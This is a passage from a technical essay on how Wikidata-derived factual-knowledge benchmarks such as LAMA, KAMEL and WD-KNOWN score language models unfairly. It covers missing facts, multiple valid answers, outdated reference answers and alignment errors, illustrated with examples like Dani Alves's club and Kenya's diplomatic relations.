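| Language spoken | 2,148,775 | 7,134,543 | 77% |
| Language of a written work | 14,140,453 | 24,990,161 | 64% |
| Citizenship | 4,206,684 | 4,616,601 | 52% |
| Developer | 42,379 | 29,349 | 41% |
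| Official language | 19,678 | 6,776 | 26% |
| Shares a border with | 6,946 | 222 | 3% |
| Capital | 111,171 | 973 | 1% |

Across the 16 relations, Wikidata had 38.7 million statements and 46.9 million cases where a subject had no statement for the relation. Editors have since filled some of these gaps, as Wikidata has grown from about 1.2 billion statements to 1.65 billion.

An empty value for a person's native language is almost always a missing fact, but an empty value for a territory's capital may not be, because some territories have no capital. The counts also leave out incomplete lists, which matter a great deal for benchmarks. The 3 percent for borders covers only places with no neighbor recorded. A country with two of its nine neighbors recorded counts as filled, so the table doesn't show the other seven as missing.

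### What the absence of a fact means

Whether a triple $(s, r, o)$ that is missing from a knowledge base should be treated as false depends on which of three assumptions one adopts. Here $D$ is the set of facts in the knowledge base and, as before, $W$ is the set of all facts in the world.

- Under the **closed-world assumption**, whatever is absent is false: if $(s, r, o) \notin D$, then $(s, r, o) \notin W$.
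- Under the **open-world assumption**, an absent triple may be true or false, and the knowledge base gives no answer.
- Under the **partial-completeness assumption**, an absent triple is false if $D$ contains at least one other object for the same subject and relation. If it contains none, the answer is unknown.

Razniewski and colleagues illustrate three assumptions about missing facts with a small knowledge base that lists only Polish citizenship for Marie Curie. The answer to whether she was a Russian citizen is "no" under the closed-world assumption and "unknown" under the open-world assumption. It is also "no" under partial completeness, which treats her list of citizenships as complete because it has at least one entry. Both "no" answers are wrong, since she also held Russian and French citizenship. If the knowledge base records no pets for her, only the closed-world assumption gives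 a "no" to whether she had a dog.

The closed-world assumption, that any fact not listed is false, makes sense for a company's list of its own employees. Most large knowledge bases built from the web instead use the open-world assumption, that a missing fact is unknown. A benchmark built from such data implicitly switches to the closed-world assumption, because it scores every answer outside the list as 0 and has no separate mark for "unknown".

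The weaker partial-completeness assumption would be enough to justify these marks, because the benchmark only asks about subjects for which it has at least one object. How reasonable the assumption is depends on the relation. According to Razniewski and colleagues, it works very well for properties that everyone has and that take one or very few values, such as a birthplace. It is much harder to tell whether a list of someone's spouses is complete. For some relations, such as hobbies, nobody can say what a complete list would be. Einstein played the violin, but it is unclear whether eating chocolate was also one of his hobbies.

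### False rejections and unasked questions

For a given subject and relation in the benchmark, let $A$ be the set of stored objects and $T$ the set of true ones. If the model's answer is in $T$ but not in $A$, the benchmark marks a true answer as wrong. This false rejection can only lower the score.

If Wikidata has no entry for a subject, or no value for the relation, the missing fact cannot affect a model's score, because a benchmark made from Wikidata has no question about it. At the time of the 2023 count, such a benchmark could not have included the native languages of 7.9 million people, so a model would have had the same score whether it could name all of those languages or none.

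The choice of facts can greatly affect a model's score, even when all the facts come from Wikidata. *Evaluating Language Models for Knowledge Base Completion* (Veseli, Singhania and colleagues, 2023) introduced WD-KNOWN, a benchmark of almost 4 million facts about nearly 3 million subjects. It keeps LAMA's 41 relations but samples subjects at random, including those without a Wikipedia article. Veseli and colleagues sorted BERT's answers by confidence and measured the share of questions it could answer while keeping 90 percent of its answers correct. For headquarters, the share fell from 52 percent on LAMA to 4 percent on WD-KNOWN, and for "is the capital of" it fell from 81 percent to 0.6 percent. For native language, it fell only from 68 to 61 percent, probably because names often suggest the language.

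Obscure subjects only partly explain these drops. About 47 percent of the objects in WD-KNOWN are longer than one token, so BERT cannot predict them. WD-KNOWN is also still a sample of Wikidata, so, like LAMA, it lacks facts that nobody has entered.

Statisticians have ways to estimate how many things a list lacks, and some of them work on Wikidata. One method, which Razniewski and colleagues describe, treats each edit as a random draw from the real world, much as a biologist nets fish in a pond. Let $C$ be the number of entries in a class, $n$ the number of different entries that editors touched in some period, and $f_1$ the number they touched exactly once. The estimated true size of the class is

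$$\hat{N} = \frac{C}{1 - f_1/n}.$$

Some estimators use repeated edits to judge how many entries a class is missing. If editors keep coming across the same entries, the list is probably nearly complete. If a class has 1,000 entries, and editors touched 200 of them, 50 only once, the estimated total is $1{,}000/0.75 \approx 1{,}333$, so about 333 entries are missing. In tests on eight Wikidata classes, such estimators approached the true number for five. They work only for well-defined classes, and they estimate how many entries are missing without identifying them, so they can't supply the questions missing from a benchmark.

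### Kenya's diplomatic relations and Joe Cocker's record label

Petroni and colleagues printed a sample of BERT-large's answers to LAMA prompts, which includes true answers that are marked wrong. For the prompt "Kenya maintains diplomatic relations with ...", the reference answer is Uganda. BERT-large ranks India first, with a probability of about 5 percent, followed by Uganda with about 4 percent, and then Tanzania, China and Pakistan. All five answers are true. Kenya has diplomatic relations with each of these countries, and Kenya and India have high commissions in each other's capitals. BERT-large's first choice still scores 0 because it is compared only with the reference answer.

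BERT's answer of India is weak evidence that it knew about Kenya's foreign policy. Most countries have relations with most others, so almost any large country would have been a true answer. A benchmark with the complete list would no longer reject India, but it would also accept nearly any other country. For relations like this one, correcting false rejections makes it easier to score well by guessing.

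The second example is a prompt about Joe Cocker's music label, and the reference answer is Capitol. BERT-large's top five answers are EMI, BMG, Universal, Capitol and Columbia. EMI owned Capitol when Cocker recorded for it in the 1980s, and EMI also released some of his later albums directly. EMI is a true answer to the question as worded, though a strict judge might insist on the subsidiary's name for the Capitol records.

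Both relations can have several objects for one subject. A model may have learned all of them, but it can rank only one first. If a benchmark stores $k$ true objects as $k$ separate questions with the same prompt, and compares the model's top answer with one object at a time, even a perfect model gets only one of the $k$ questions right.

### What LAMA's filter can and cannot fix

Petroni and colleagues anticipated this problem. Their paper describes a filter, taken from earlier research on knowledge bases, that removes the other valid objects from the candidates before the model's ranking is scored. Suppose LAMA stored all five of BERT's answers about Kenya. Without the filter, BERT would answer "India" to all five questions and get one right. With the filter, it would get all five right. When the stored answer is Uganda, for example, the program would delete India, Tanzania, China and Pakistan,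 and Uganda would move to the top.

Wiland and colleagues instead write that LAMA accepts only one answer per query and counts other correct answers as errors. In their example, the query is about Germany's borders and the expected answer is Poland, so "Denmark" counts as wrong. They cite *KAMEL*, in which Kalo and Fichtel (2022) make the same complaint about a question on which language Barack Obama speaks. If the stored answer is English, a model that answers Indonesian gets no credit, although Wikidata lists both. Neither paper mentions the filter.

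It is unclear from the three papers whether the filter was used for the published scores. The description of the filter is also unclear, because the filter is supposed to remove valid objects found in "the training data", but LAMA has only test data. The phrase probably comes from the earlier research, in which systems learned from a training set of triples. The printed examples are not evidence either way, since they may show the ranking before filtering.

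The answer has limited importance because a filter can remove only objects that are in the data. Suppose LAMA stored only Uganda and Tanzania for Kenya. The filter would delete Tanzania for the Uganda question and Uganda for the Tanzania question, but India would remain BERT's top answer to both. BERT would therefore get both questions wrong with or without the filter.

Kalo and Fichtel counted 31,479 pairs of a subject and a relation in LAMA's T-REx part, of which only 1,035 have more than one stored object. Those 1,035 pairs account for 3,595 of the 34,039 facts, since every other pair supplies one fact. If the filter used LAMA's own list, it therefore had something to remove in at most 11 percent of the questions. Even if all 3,595 facts belonged to N-M relations, which have 13,096 questions, the filter would have had nothing to remove in 73 percent of the N-M questions. Unless the filter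 drew on a longer list, Wiland and colleagues' description is right for most of these questions, whether or not the code contains a filter.

Some of the absent objects may well be in Wikidata. Either the alignment in T-REx or LAMA's own selection can separate India from Uganda. A filter that checked all of Wikidata would recover those objects, but not the ones nobody has entered.

A filter also scores a model differently from a list of accepted answers. Suppose LAMA stored both EMI and Capitol as Joe Cocker's record labels, and BMG and Universal are wrong. A list of accepted answers would count BERT's first choice, EMI, as correct. With the filter, BERT would pass the EMI question but fail the Capitol one, because BMG and Universal still rank above Capitol once EMI is removed. The filter tests whether the model ranks each true object above every false one, which is harder than giving one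 true answer.

### When people checked the answers

Veseli and colleagues asked crowdworkers to check answers from BERT-large that Wikidata does not contain. They tested seven relations, fine-tuning the model or adjusting the prompts for some of them. For each relation, they took subjects with no value in Wikidata, kept only the model's most confident answers, and sampled 50. The crowdworkers searched the web for each of the 350 answers, copied out supporting text and chose one of five ratings from true to false. The table counts "unknown" as not true.

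| Relation | True or plausible | True, with evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Citizenship | 90% | 52% |
| Native language | 82% | 48% |
| Language spoken | 82% | 46% |
| Headquarters | 82% | 34% |
| Language of a film | 76% | 56% |
| Developer | 62% | 50% |
| Manufacturer | 22% | 20% |
| All seven | 71% | 44% |

The workers found evidence for 153 of the 350 answers and thought another 95 plausible. Plausible answers are common because a name can suggest the answer. For example, Marcus Adams's Wikipedia article never mentions his native language, but his name makes English a likely answer. For manufacturers, where a name usually offers less help, most answers were false.

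Veseli and colleagues followed up with GPT-3, a much larger model, using the same method for 16 relations. Crowdworkers checked 800 confident answers, and those rated "correct" or "likely" were counted as true. The share counted as true ranged from 14 percent for capitals to 100 percent for official languages, with 24 percent for owners and 72 percent for borders. Veseli and colleagues report 90 percent overall, but that figure gives more weight to relations in which GPT-3 could add millions of facts. The plain average of the 16 relations is 74 percent. Capitals probably did badly because Wikidata already has nearly all of them, so the few remaining gaps are mostly places where there is little to add.

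A grader that followed the closed-world assumption would have rejected all of these answers, though most were true or likely. Still, the 71 and 74 percent figures don't estimate how often the answers LAMA scores as zero are actually correct, because Veseli and colleagues selected confident answers, whereas a benchmark scores every answer. They also looked at subjects with no stored object, while LAMA's questions always have at least one. To measure false rejections in LAMA, people would have to check a random sample of the answers it marks as wrong, and nobody seems to have published such a check.

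The nearest substitutes are studies that scored the same system before and after someone corrected the list. *Inferring Missing Entity Type Instances for Knowledge Base Completion* (2015) did this with programs that predicted what type of thing an entry in Freebase, an older knowledge base, describes. When people judged the 100 most confident predictions, one program's score rose from 87.7 to 97.3 and another's from 84.9 to 91.5. Of 179 different predictions they judged, 17 were still missing from Freebase when the paper was submitted.

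More recently, *Using Large Language Models for Knowledge Engineering (LLMKE)* (Zhang, Reklos and colleagues, 2023) described a GPT-4 entry in a competition where systems had to list all the objects for a given subject and one of 21 relations, or none if there were none. The researchers scored it twice, once against answers they had queried from Wikidata and once on the competition's website, where the organizers had revised the answers. The scores are in F1, which combines precision (the share of the model's answers that are on the list) with recall (the share of the list that the model gives).

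GPT-4's F1 for the elements in a chemical compound was 0.843 on the Wikidata answers and 0.998 on the revised ones. Nearly all of the change was in precision, which rose from 0.787 to 0.996. On average, about a fifth of the elements that GPT-4 named for a compound counted as errors only because Wikidata's list lacked them. Zhang and colleagues also report that Wikidata was missing a large number of elements for this relation. F1 for members of bands hardly changed, from 0.581 to 0.584. The band lists may still have been incomplete, because nothing settles who belonged to a band the way a chemical formula settles which elements are in a compound. The paper reports no manual check of a sample, so it doesn't give the share of answers that were true for the other relations.

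### Partial repairs

KAMEL, the benchmark by Kalo and Fichtel, stores a set of answers for each question. They aligned Wikidata with the full text of English Wikipedia, grouped the triples by subject and relation, and drew 200 test questions for each of 234 relations. About 9 percent of the questions (4,296 of 46,800) have several answers, compared with 3 percent in LAMA. The prompt includes a few solved examples with answers separated by semicolons, and the score is again F1.

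In one worked example, Wikidata lists five languages for the actress Natalie Portman: English, Spanish, Hebrew, Japanese and French. A model that answers English, Spanish, French and Italian has a precision of 75 percent, because three of its four answers are on the list, and a recall of 60 percent. If she also spoke Italian and nobody had recorded it, the true precision would be 100 percent and the true recall 67 percent. If the missing language were German instead, which the model didn't name, the true recall would be 50 percent. An incomplete list can therefore make measured precision too low and measured recall either too low or too high.

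KAMEL's lists may be shorter than Wikidata's because they include only triples that also appear in Wikipedia's text. Kalo and Fichtel excluded questions with more than ten answers, which would rule out Kenya's diplomatic relations, but the whole relation is already absent from KAMEL because it had too few instances. The largest model they tested, OPT-13b, averaged 17.6 percent. All models did worse on questions with several answers, and scores were only a little above 5 percent on those with two. Kalo and Fichtel suspect the format is the cause, since the randomly chosen examples often had a single answer and so did not show the model that it should give more. A low score on those questions may therefore reflect the format as well as missing knowledge.

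KAMEL also accepts alternative names for the same object, but this addresses a separate problem from missing objects. MyriadLAMA, another descendant of LAMA, adds many differently worded prompts for each fact in LAMA-UHN, but extra wordings don't add a citizenship or record label that Wikidata lacks. WikiFact, the factual-knowledge test in the HELM benchmark suite, has the same limit. Zhang and colleagues note that it was built from Wikidata relations and triples, so its reference answers omit any true object missing from those triples.

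Wiland and colleagues dropped relations whose lists of objects were often incomplete, such as "made from material", for which Wikidata often names only the main components. This reduces the number of correct answers marked wrong, but the benchmark no longer measures what a model knows about the dropped relations.

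## Outdated facts

A list of accepted answers can be complete when it is compiled but become wrong later, because governments change and companies move their headquarters. A benchmark keeps the version of each fact it started with.

### Three dates

Whether an answer is true, and whether it earns a mark, depends on three dates:

- The **snapshot date**, $t_S$, fixes the reference answer.
- The **training cutoff**, $t_C$, is when the model's training text ends, so it limits what the model could have learned.
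- The **test date**, $t_T$, decides what a user would accept as true today.

If a benchmark recorded its facts correctly, its reference answer is the one that was true when they were recorded. A model that learned everything up to its training cutoff gives the answer that was true at the cutoff, and it is marked correct only if the two answers match. The answer that is true on the day of the test doesn't affect the score.

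LAMA's prompt "Dani Alves plays with" has the reference answer Barcelona. T-REx took its triples from a Wikidata dump of 3 May 2017, but Alves had already left Barcelona by then. FC Barcelona's *Dani Alves* dates his departure to the summer of 2016, and UEFA's *Snap shot*, from 7 April 2017, calls Juventus his new club. Llama 2's training text ended in September 2022, more than five years after the dump, according to *Detecting Outdated Knowledge in Large Language Models* (Elbadry, Heakl and colleagues, 2026).

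| Date | Role | Alves's club | Mark for that answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 May 2017 | Snapshot | Juventus | 0 |
| September 2022 | Training cutoff | UNAM (Mexico) | 0 |
| December 2026 | Test | None, as he is a former player | 0 |

Juventus and UNAM were each the correct answer on one of these dates, but LAMA marks both wrong. It accepts Barcelona, which was not correct on any of them. Barcelona would have been correct for a model whose training text ended in the spring of 2022, because Alves had returned there that January for half a season.

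BERT-large also failed this question about Dani Alves, but not because of the dates. Petroni and colleagues list its top five answers as Santos, Porto, Sporting, Brazil and Portugal. Alves never played for any of the three clubs, although he played for Brazil's national team until 2022.

The reference answer probably reflects text even older than the snapshot. The corpus of Wikipedia abstracts behind T-REx came out in 2016, but Elsahar and colleagues do not give the date of the abstracts. DBpedia based its release 2015-04 on Wikipedia dumps from February and March 2015, when Alves was still at Barcelona. If the abstracts are about that old, the pipeline could match Barcelona, but not Juventus, to his article, even if Wikidata had both. For facts that changed between the abstracts and the snapshot, T-REx would then tend to include only the older version.

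### What a truthy dump keeps and drops

Under Wikidata's *Help:Ranking*, editors should keep a value that is no longer true and add its start and end times. Each value also has one of three ranks. Past values stay at "normal", the default, and the current value should become "preferred", so a city's present mayor ranks above all the former ones. "Deprecated" is for errors and for claims that were never correct, such as the Earth being the center of the cosmos, so former mayors should not get that rank.

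The truthy dump that T-REx used contains only a selection of these values. For a given subject and relation, let $P$ be the values with preferred rank and $N$ those with normal rank. By the rule in Wikimedia's *RDF binding*, the dump contains

$$\text{truthy}(s, r) = \begin{cases} P & \text{if } P \neq \varnothing, \\ N & \text{otherwise,} \end{cases}$$

and never a deprecated value. The format also drops the ranks themselves and, as Wikimedia documents, all qualifiers, including start and end times.

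This works well if an editor has marked the current value. If Juventus had been the only club marked as preferred in May 2017, the dump would have contained Juventus and not Barcelona. Barcelona is in T-REx, so editors had either marked no club as preferred or marked Barcelona and not updated it. In the first case, the dump would have listed all of Alves's recorded clubs, with nothing to show which was current. Such omissions seem common. On Wikimedia Phabricator, the project's bug tracker, one editor complained that most new users don't notice ranks and described dozens of edits that added statements without the right rank.

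The triple (Dani Alves, member of sports team, Barcelona) means only that he played for Barcelona at some time, which is true. LAMA's template puts it in the present tense, and the dump has no dates from which a program could work out when the sentence was true. The correct answer also depends on when someone runs the prompt. It was Paris Saint-Germain in 2018 and UNAM in late 2022, while the reference answer stayed Barcelona.

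### Which LAMA relations change

Piryani, Mert and Jatowt (2026), in *How often do Answers Change?*, sort questions by how often their answers change and by whether that frequency depends on the context. Nobody seems to have done this for LAMA. Petroni and colleagues print an example prompt for 23 of the 41 relations, and the meaning of each relation allows a rough sorting:

| How the answer behaves | Relations |
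|---|---|
| Practically fixed | Place of birth, place of death, native language, original language of a film, country of origin, named after, continent, subclass of, consists of |
| Changes occasionally | Country, official language, location, diplomatic relations, languages used, profession, playing position, manufacturer, developer |
| Changes often | Sports team, political party, position held, record label, owner |

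Because LAMA's average gives every relation the same weight, the five relations in the last row determine 12 percent of the T-REx score. Facts in some of the 18 relations without a printed example can change too, such as the location of a company's headquarters. But many facts in the last row can no longer change because their subjects are dead. For example, one prompt is about the position of Pope Clement VII, who died in 1534. The share of LAMA's reference answers that are out of date could so be well below 12 percent, but no one appears to have counted them.

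### How much of a benchmark goes out of date

The most detailed count comes from *When Benchmarks Age* (Jiang, Chang and colleagues, 2025), which covers other benchmarks. It examined five popular question sets and eight language models. It first used Qwen2.5-14B, a language model, to pick out the time-sensitive questions, meaning those with a checkable answer that can change. Three people labeled 150 questions to test this step. The model found every time-sensitive question and was 90 percent accurate overall.

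A program then searched the web on 18 and 19 July 2025 for the current answer to each time-sensitive question. It tried Wikipedia first, which supplied only 22.3 percent of the answers, and ran up to 15 Google searches when Wikipedia didn't have the answer. People checked 105 of the results and judged 89.5 percent of them accurate. Finally, a language model (the "LLM judge") decided which answers stated the same fact.

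Let $g_i$ be the benchmark's answer to question $i$, $w_i$ the answer from the web, $y_i$ the model's output and $n$ the number of time-sensitive questions. The expression $\mathbb{1}[\cdot]$ is 1 if the condition in brackets holds and 0 otherwise. The three metrics are

$$\text{Dataset Drift Score} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbb{1}[g_i \neq w_i],$$

$$\text{Evaluation Misleading Rate} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbb{1}[y_i = w_i \text{ and } y_i \neq g_i],$$

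$$\text{Temporal Alignment Gap} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \big(\mathbb{1}[y_i = w_i] - \mathbb{1}[y_i = g_i]\big).$$

The drift score is the share of questions whose stored answer is outdated. The misleading rate is the share on which the model gives the current answer but is marked wrong. For example, SelfAware's stored answer for the world's most populous country is still China, so a model that answers India is marked wrong. The alignment gap is positive if the model's answers match the web more often than they match the benchmark.

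The drift scores, which range from 24 to 64 percent, are shares of the time-sensitive questions only. The last column shows each score multiplied by the proportion of questions that are time-sensitive, which gives the share of the whole benchmark.

| Benchmark | Released | Time-sensitive | Outdated among these | Outdated overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | July 2017 | 2.2% of 11,313 | 37.1% | 0.8% |
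| BoolQ | May 2019 | 13.8% of 3,270 | 63.8% | 8.8% |
| Natural Questions | July 2019 | 10.2% of 7,830 | 24.2% | 2.5% |
| TruthfulQA | May 2022 | 19.6% of 817 | 36.9% | 7.2% |
| SelfAware | July 2023 | 11.2% of 2,475 | 28.3% | 3.2% |

In total, about 710 of 25,705 questions, or 2.8 percent, have an outdated answer. Even this may be too high, because about a tenth of the web answers were wrong, and a wrong web answer usually makes a correct stored answer look outdated. The drift score also includes answers that were wrong from the beginning.

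The paper's figure of 63.8 percent outdated answers for BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, doesn't fit its other results. GPT-4o-mini agreed with the web on 77.8 percent of BoolQ's time-sensitive questions, and on 17.1 percent it agreed with the web but not with the benchmark. It therefore agreed with both on 60.7 percent, so the benchmark's stored answers must match the web on at least those questions. At most 39.3 percent of the stored answers can be outdated, unless the LLM judge was inconsistent. The drift scores for BoolQ and Natural Questions, the highest and lowest reported, also match Qwen2.5-14B's rates of agreement with the web on those benchmarks to two decimal places. This may be a coincidence or a copying error.

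Jiang, Chang and colleagues did not test T-REx, and the five benchmarks they tested consist of questions rather than converted triples, so the range of 24 to 64 percent can't be applied to LAMA or fmeval. A benchmark's age is also a poor guide to how outdated it is. Natural Questions was six years old at the time of the search and SelfAware only two, yet SelfAware has the higher drift score, perhaps because it took many of its questions from older datasets.

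### Why newer models can lose more

An outdated benchmark penalizes models for having learned newer facts. If a prime minister left office in 2021, a model trained on text up to 2020 will name that person and match the answer in a 2017 benchmark. A model trained on text up to 2024 will be marked wrong if it has learned who the successor is. This can reverse the ranking of two models.

The misleading rates partly support this. The table shows plain averages over the five benchmarks, as percentages of the time-sensitive questions. The fourth column shows the rate of the opposite error, where the model gives the benchmark's answer and the web has a different one. Subtracting the fourth column from the third gives the alignment gap, apart from rounding.

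| Model | Released | Current answer rejected | Outdated answer accepted | Alignment gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | July 2023 | 12.1 | 11.5 | +0.6 |
| Llama 3 8B | April 2024 | 11.5 | 13.4 | −1.9 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | July 2024 | 11.0 | 13.4 | −2.4 |
| GPT-4o-mini | July 2024 | 21.3 | 10.2 | +11.1 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | September 2024 | 9.7 | 12.1 | −2.4 |
| Ministral 8B | September 2024 | 15.7 | 11.0 | +4.8 |
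| Qwen2.5 7B | September 2024 | 14.7 | 9.6 | +5.1 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | September 2024 | 17.0 | 10.7 | +6.3 |

Jiang, Chang and colleagues conclude that newer models are more vulnerable to having current answers marked wrong, citing GPT-4o-mini and Qwen2.5 14B. Within the Llama family, however, the rate of these rejections falls with each release. Llama 3.2 3B gives fewer current answers than Llama 2 7B, probably because it has less than half as many parameters, so fewer of its answers can be rejected for being current. The penalty depends on how many current answers a model can give, and a later release date only makes it more likely that the model can give them. GPT-4o-mini, which has the highest rate of rejections, gave the web's answer to 52 percent of the time-sensitive questions, compared with 28 percent for Llama 2 7B.

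All eight models are from 2023 and 2024, and the seven whose size is known have at most 14 billion parameters. Answers from the leading models of 2026 reflect far more recent facts, so those models should lose more marks on the outdated questions than these eight did. The effect on a whole benchmark is limited, because most questions are not time-sensitive. To correct a score, Jiang, Chang and colleagues add the alignment gap multiplied by the share of time-sensitive questions. For GPT-4o-mini, the correction is 0.2 points on TriviaQA and 3.1 on TruthfulQA.

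On BoolQ, which supplies a passage with each question, models can also copy outdated answers from the passages. GPT-4o-mini's alignment gap was +4.4 points without the passages and −14.9 with them. Jiang, Chang and colleagues count this as a further distortion, but BoolQ is a reading test, so a model that follows an outdated passage is doing the task as intended.

Models also tend to answer as if their training had ended earlier than it did, which reduces the penalty from outdated benchmark answers. *Auditing a KB Elicitation of Frontier LLM Knowledge* (2025) examined GPTKB, a knowledge base made by asking GPT-4.1 for everything it knows. Among its 2.7 million triples with a date as the object, the most common year is 2020, although the model's stated cutoff is June 2024. *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?* (2026) had models complete sentences about when recurring events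 last took place. The answers implied widely scattered years, mostly well before the cutoff. If a model still gives the answer from 2018 or 2020, an old benchmark will mark it correct more often than the model's cutoff would suggest.

### Tests that keep the dates

Several benchmarks keep the dates that T-REx lost. TempLAMA (Dhingra et al., 2022) takes facts from Wikidata and gives the year with each prompt. *ViAdminShift* (2026) describes two others, TimeQA and TempReason, that also ask for a Wikidata fact at a stated time. DyKnow (2024) instead looks up the current value in Wikidata when someone runs the test, so its answers are as recent as the last edit.

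Anyone who writes time-sensitive questions by hand has to keep updating them. *Harnessing Temporal Databases for Systematic Evaluation of Factual Time-Sensitive Question-Answering* (2025) automates this work with a program called TDBench. TDBench picks facts from a database that records when each one was true, writes a database query with a time condition, and has a language model turn the query into a question. *ViAdminShift* covers a single event, Vietnam's 2025 administrative reform. It stores the answers from before the reform and includes administrative units that the reform didn't change, so a tester can tell whether a model lacks information about the reform or about the area in general.

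Telling outdated answers from invented ones requires the full history of a fact. Elbadry and colleagues point out that TempLAMA lacks these histories, and they built a dataset that includes them, with 3,511 questions about 1,342 facts in four relations: head of government, head coach, chair and owner. Each question specifies a year between 2010 and 2026, and a program compares the answer with everyone listed as having held the position in an April 2026 Wikidata snapshot.

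Their examples from Llama 2 7B include three kinds of error. Asked who coaches the football club Paris Saint-Germain in 2026, it names Thomas Tuchel, who had left before the model's training cutoff. For the governor of Pennsylvania in 2024, it gives Tom Wolf, who was still in office at the cutoff. For the 2026 coach of the Croatian club NK Lokomotiva, it gives a name that appears nowhere in Wikidata's recorded history. LAMA would score all three as 0. The last kind may include some true answers, since Wikidata's history can have gaps.

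A model's confidence does not reveal which of its answers are out of date. Elbadry and colleagues tested six models of up to 9 billion parameters, with cutoffs between September 2022 and June 2024. The models gave 31 percent of the answers that were already outdated at the cutoff with more certainty than the median correct answer. Methods based on uncertainty, consistency or signs of correctness barely distinguished facts that had changed since the cutoff from those that hadn't, scoring 0.49 to 0.56 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. A simple classifier trained on the models' internal states scored 0.80 to 0.93, so the models contain some information about which facts are likely to have changed, even though their answers don't reflect it.

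### Does it help to name the date?

A defender of old benchmarks can reply that a fact from 2017 is still true of 2017. If the prompt gives the date, the reference answer stays correct, and newer models are not penalized for having learned what happened later.

Adding the snapshot's date to LAMA's prompts would not work, because the correct answer to "On 3 May 2017, Dani Alves played for ..." is Juventus, while the benchmark's answer would still be Barcelona. The correct date has to come from each statement's start and end times, so a benchmark maker would need Wikidata's full dump instead of the truthy one, and would have to drop undated statements. A year alone is often too vague. For example, Alves played for two clubs in each of 2016, 2017, 2019 and 2022. Elbadry and colleagues avoid this problem by using only years in which one person held the position throughout.

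A correct date in the question helps only if the model uses it. Hossain, Saha and colleagues (2026), in *Right Knowledge, Wrong Answer*, tested whether four models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters do so. They took 8,746 changes of office-holder between 2010 and 2024 from Wikidata, covering heads of state, heads of government, chief executives, chairpersons and head coaches. For each change, they asked who holds the office, first with a plain "Who is" question and then with "As of" and a date in the successor's term. They compared the probabilities that the model gave to the old and new names.

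Without a date, every model preferred the older holder in 53 to 54 percent of cases. To exclude successors the models had never learned, Hossain and colleagues kept only the cases in which the model gave the newer holder a reasonable probability when the question included a date. This left 28 percent of the cases for the smallest model and 66 percent for Llama 3.1 8B. In 4.1 to 10.3 percent of the remaining cases, the model preferred the older holder without a date but clearly preferred the newer one with a date. A one-line prefix with the date switched the model to the newer holder in 61 to 81 percent of these conflict cases.

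The 61 to 81 percent figure gives only limited support for dated prompts, because it covers at most a tenth of the cases that passed the filter, and Hossain and colleagues selected those cases because a date helped. When a model preferred the older holder, it usually either gave the successor too little probability even with a date or still did not clearly favor the successor. These models are small, and larger ones may respond better to dates.

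The experiment is also harder than T-REx would be with dates added to its prompts. It uses the date to elicit the newer of two facts, while T-REx would require the older one, which today's models already tend to give. Adding dates should therefore remove most of the penalty for having learned recent facts. But it also makes the test harder, because a model may have learned that Alves played for both Barcelona and Juventus without having learned when he moved. A wrong answer could then mean that the model lacks the fact or only that it has the dates wrong.

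## Wrong and contradictory facts

Dani Alves did at least play for Barcelona at one time. Other reference answers have never been true, and some true ones reach the model as a misleading question. Four kinds of error can enter between Wikidata and the finished prompt:

| Error | Example | Effect on the mark |
|---|---|---|
| The triple is false | A vandal changed Bulgaria's national anthem in Wikidata to "Despacito" | The true answer scores 0 and the stored error scores 1 |
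| The triple is true, but the matched text doesn't state it | Wikidata lists the economist Richard Tol as a former student of Vrije Universiteit Amsterdam, while the matched text mentions only that he is a professor there | Usually none, because the prompt comes from the triple |
| The template distorts the relation | LAMA asks where the French presidency "is a legal term" | Can lower or raise the score |
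| Sources disagree | Wikipedia articles date the oldest deciphered Egyptian sentence to the 28th century BC or to about 2690 BC | Depends on which account the benchmark stores |

### What the 97.8 percent measures

The accuracy figure that people quote for T-REx measures only whether the text states the triple. Elsahar and colleagues took 2,600 alignments from 700 abstracts and asked crowdworkers to accept an alignment only if the abstract explicitly stated the triple. At least five workers judged each alignment, and the majority verdict was used. One question in four had a known answer, and the researchers dropped anyone who scored below 80 percent on these.

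Nobody asked the workers whether the triple was true. In the paper's example, the sentence "Jonathan Swift was born in Dublin, Ireland" is matched to a triple that links Ireland and Dublin as country and capital. Workers should reject this match because the sentence doesn't state that Dublin is the capital. In what appears to be the file of judgments, which Elsahar posted on GitHub under the name hadyelsahar (2018), only two of five workers accepted the match between the text and Richard Tol's studies in Amsterdam, so it counted as an error. But a false triple would count as accurate if the abstract contained the same mistake.

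The accuracy also varies widely between the three aligners and between relations:

| Relation | NoSub | SPO | AllEnt |
|---|---|---|---|
| All judged alignments | 97.8% | 95.7% | 88% |
| Member of sports team | 99% | 99.7% | 100% |
| Citizenship | 95% | 100% | 91% |
| Educated at | 100% | 92% | 87.5% |
| Spouse | 100% | 94% | 75% |
| Capital | n.a. | 100% | 40% |
| Shares a border with | n.a. | 100% | 14% |

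AllEnt does badly on capitals and borders because it accepts any two entities that appear in the same sentence and are connected in Wikidata. A biography that gives a birthplace as "Paris, France" is matched to the fact that Paris is the capital of France. A sentence that lists the countries where a plant grows probably produces several matches for borders. SPO avoids this by also requiring words that express the relation.

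The figures for single relations are rough because Elsahar and colleagues don't report how many alignments each figure covers. Workers also found borders hard to judge. On average, 68.5 percent agreed with the majority, compared with 97 percent for sports teams.

Even as a measure of matching, the accuracy may be a little too high, because the workers apparently saw names and not Wikidata entries. In an abstract about the congressman Charles Franklin Ogden, they accepted a triple giving the United States as the country of "Ogden". That relation normally applies to places, so the entity linker had probably mistaken his surname for a city.

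### Which aligner LAMA used

Petroni and colleagues quote the 97.8 percent figure for "the alignment technique" without naming the aligner. The figure is for NoSub, but at least one LAMA fact must have come from another aligner. That fact is the sample record in *LAMA*, the dataset's page on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models and data. The triple is (president of the French Republic, applies to jurisdiction, France), and the matched sentence comes from the Wikipedia abstract on Andorra, whose two heads of state include the president of France.

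NoSub produces only triples that include the article's main entity, and this triple doesn't include Andorra. SPO needs words that match "applies to jurisdiction", and nothing in "the President of France" obviously does. AllEnt, with its 88 percent, is therefore the most likely source. We can't tell from one record where the other 34,038 facts came from. LAMA may well mix aligners, because Elsahar and colleagues label every released triple with the aligner that made it, and the examples on their project page include both NoSub and SPO.

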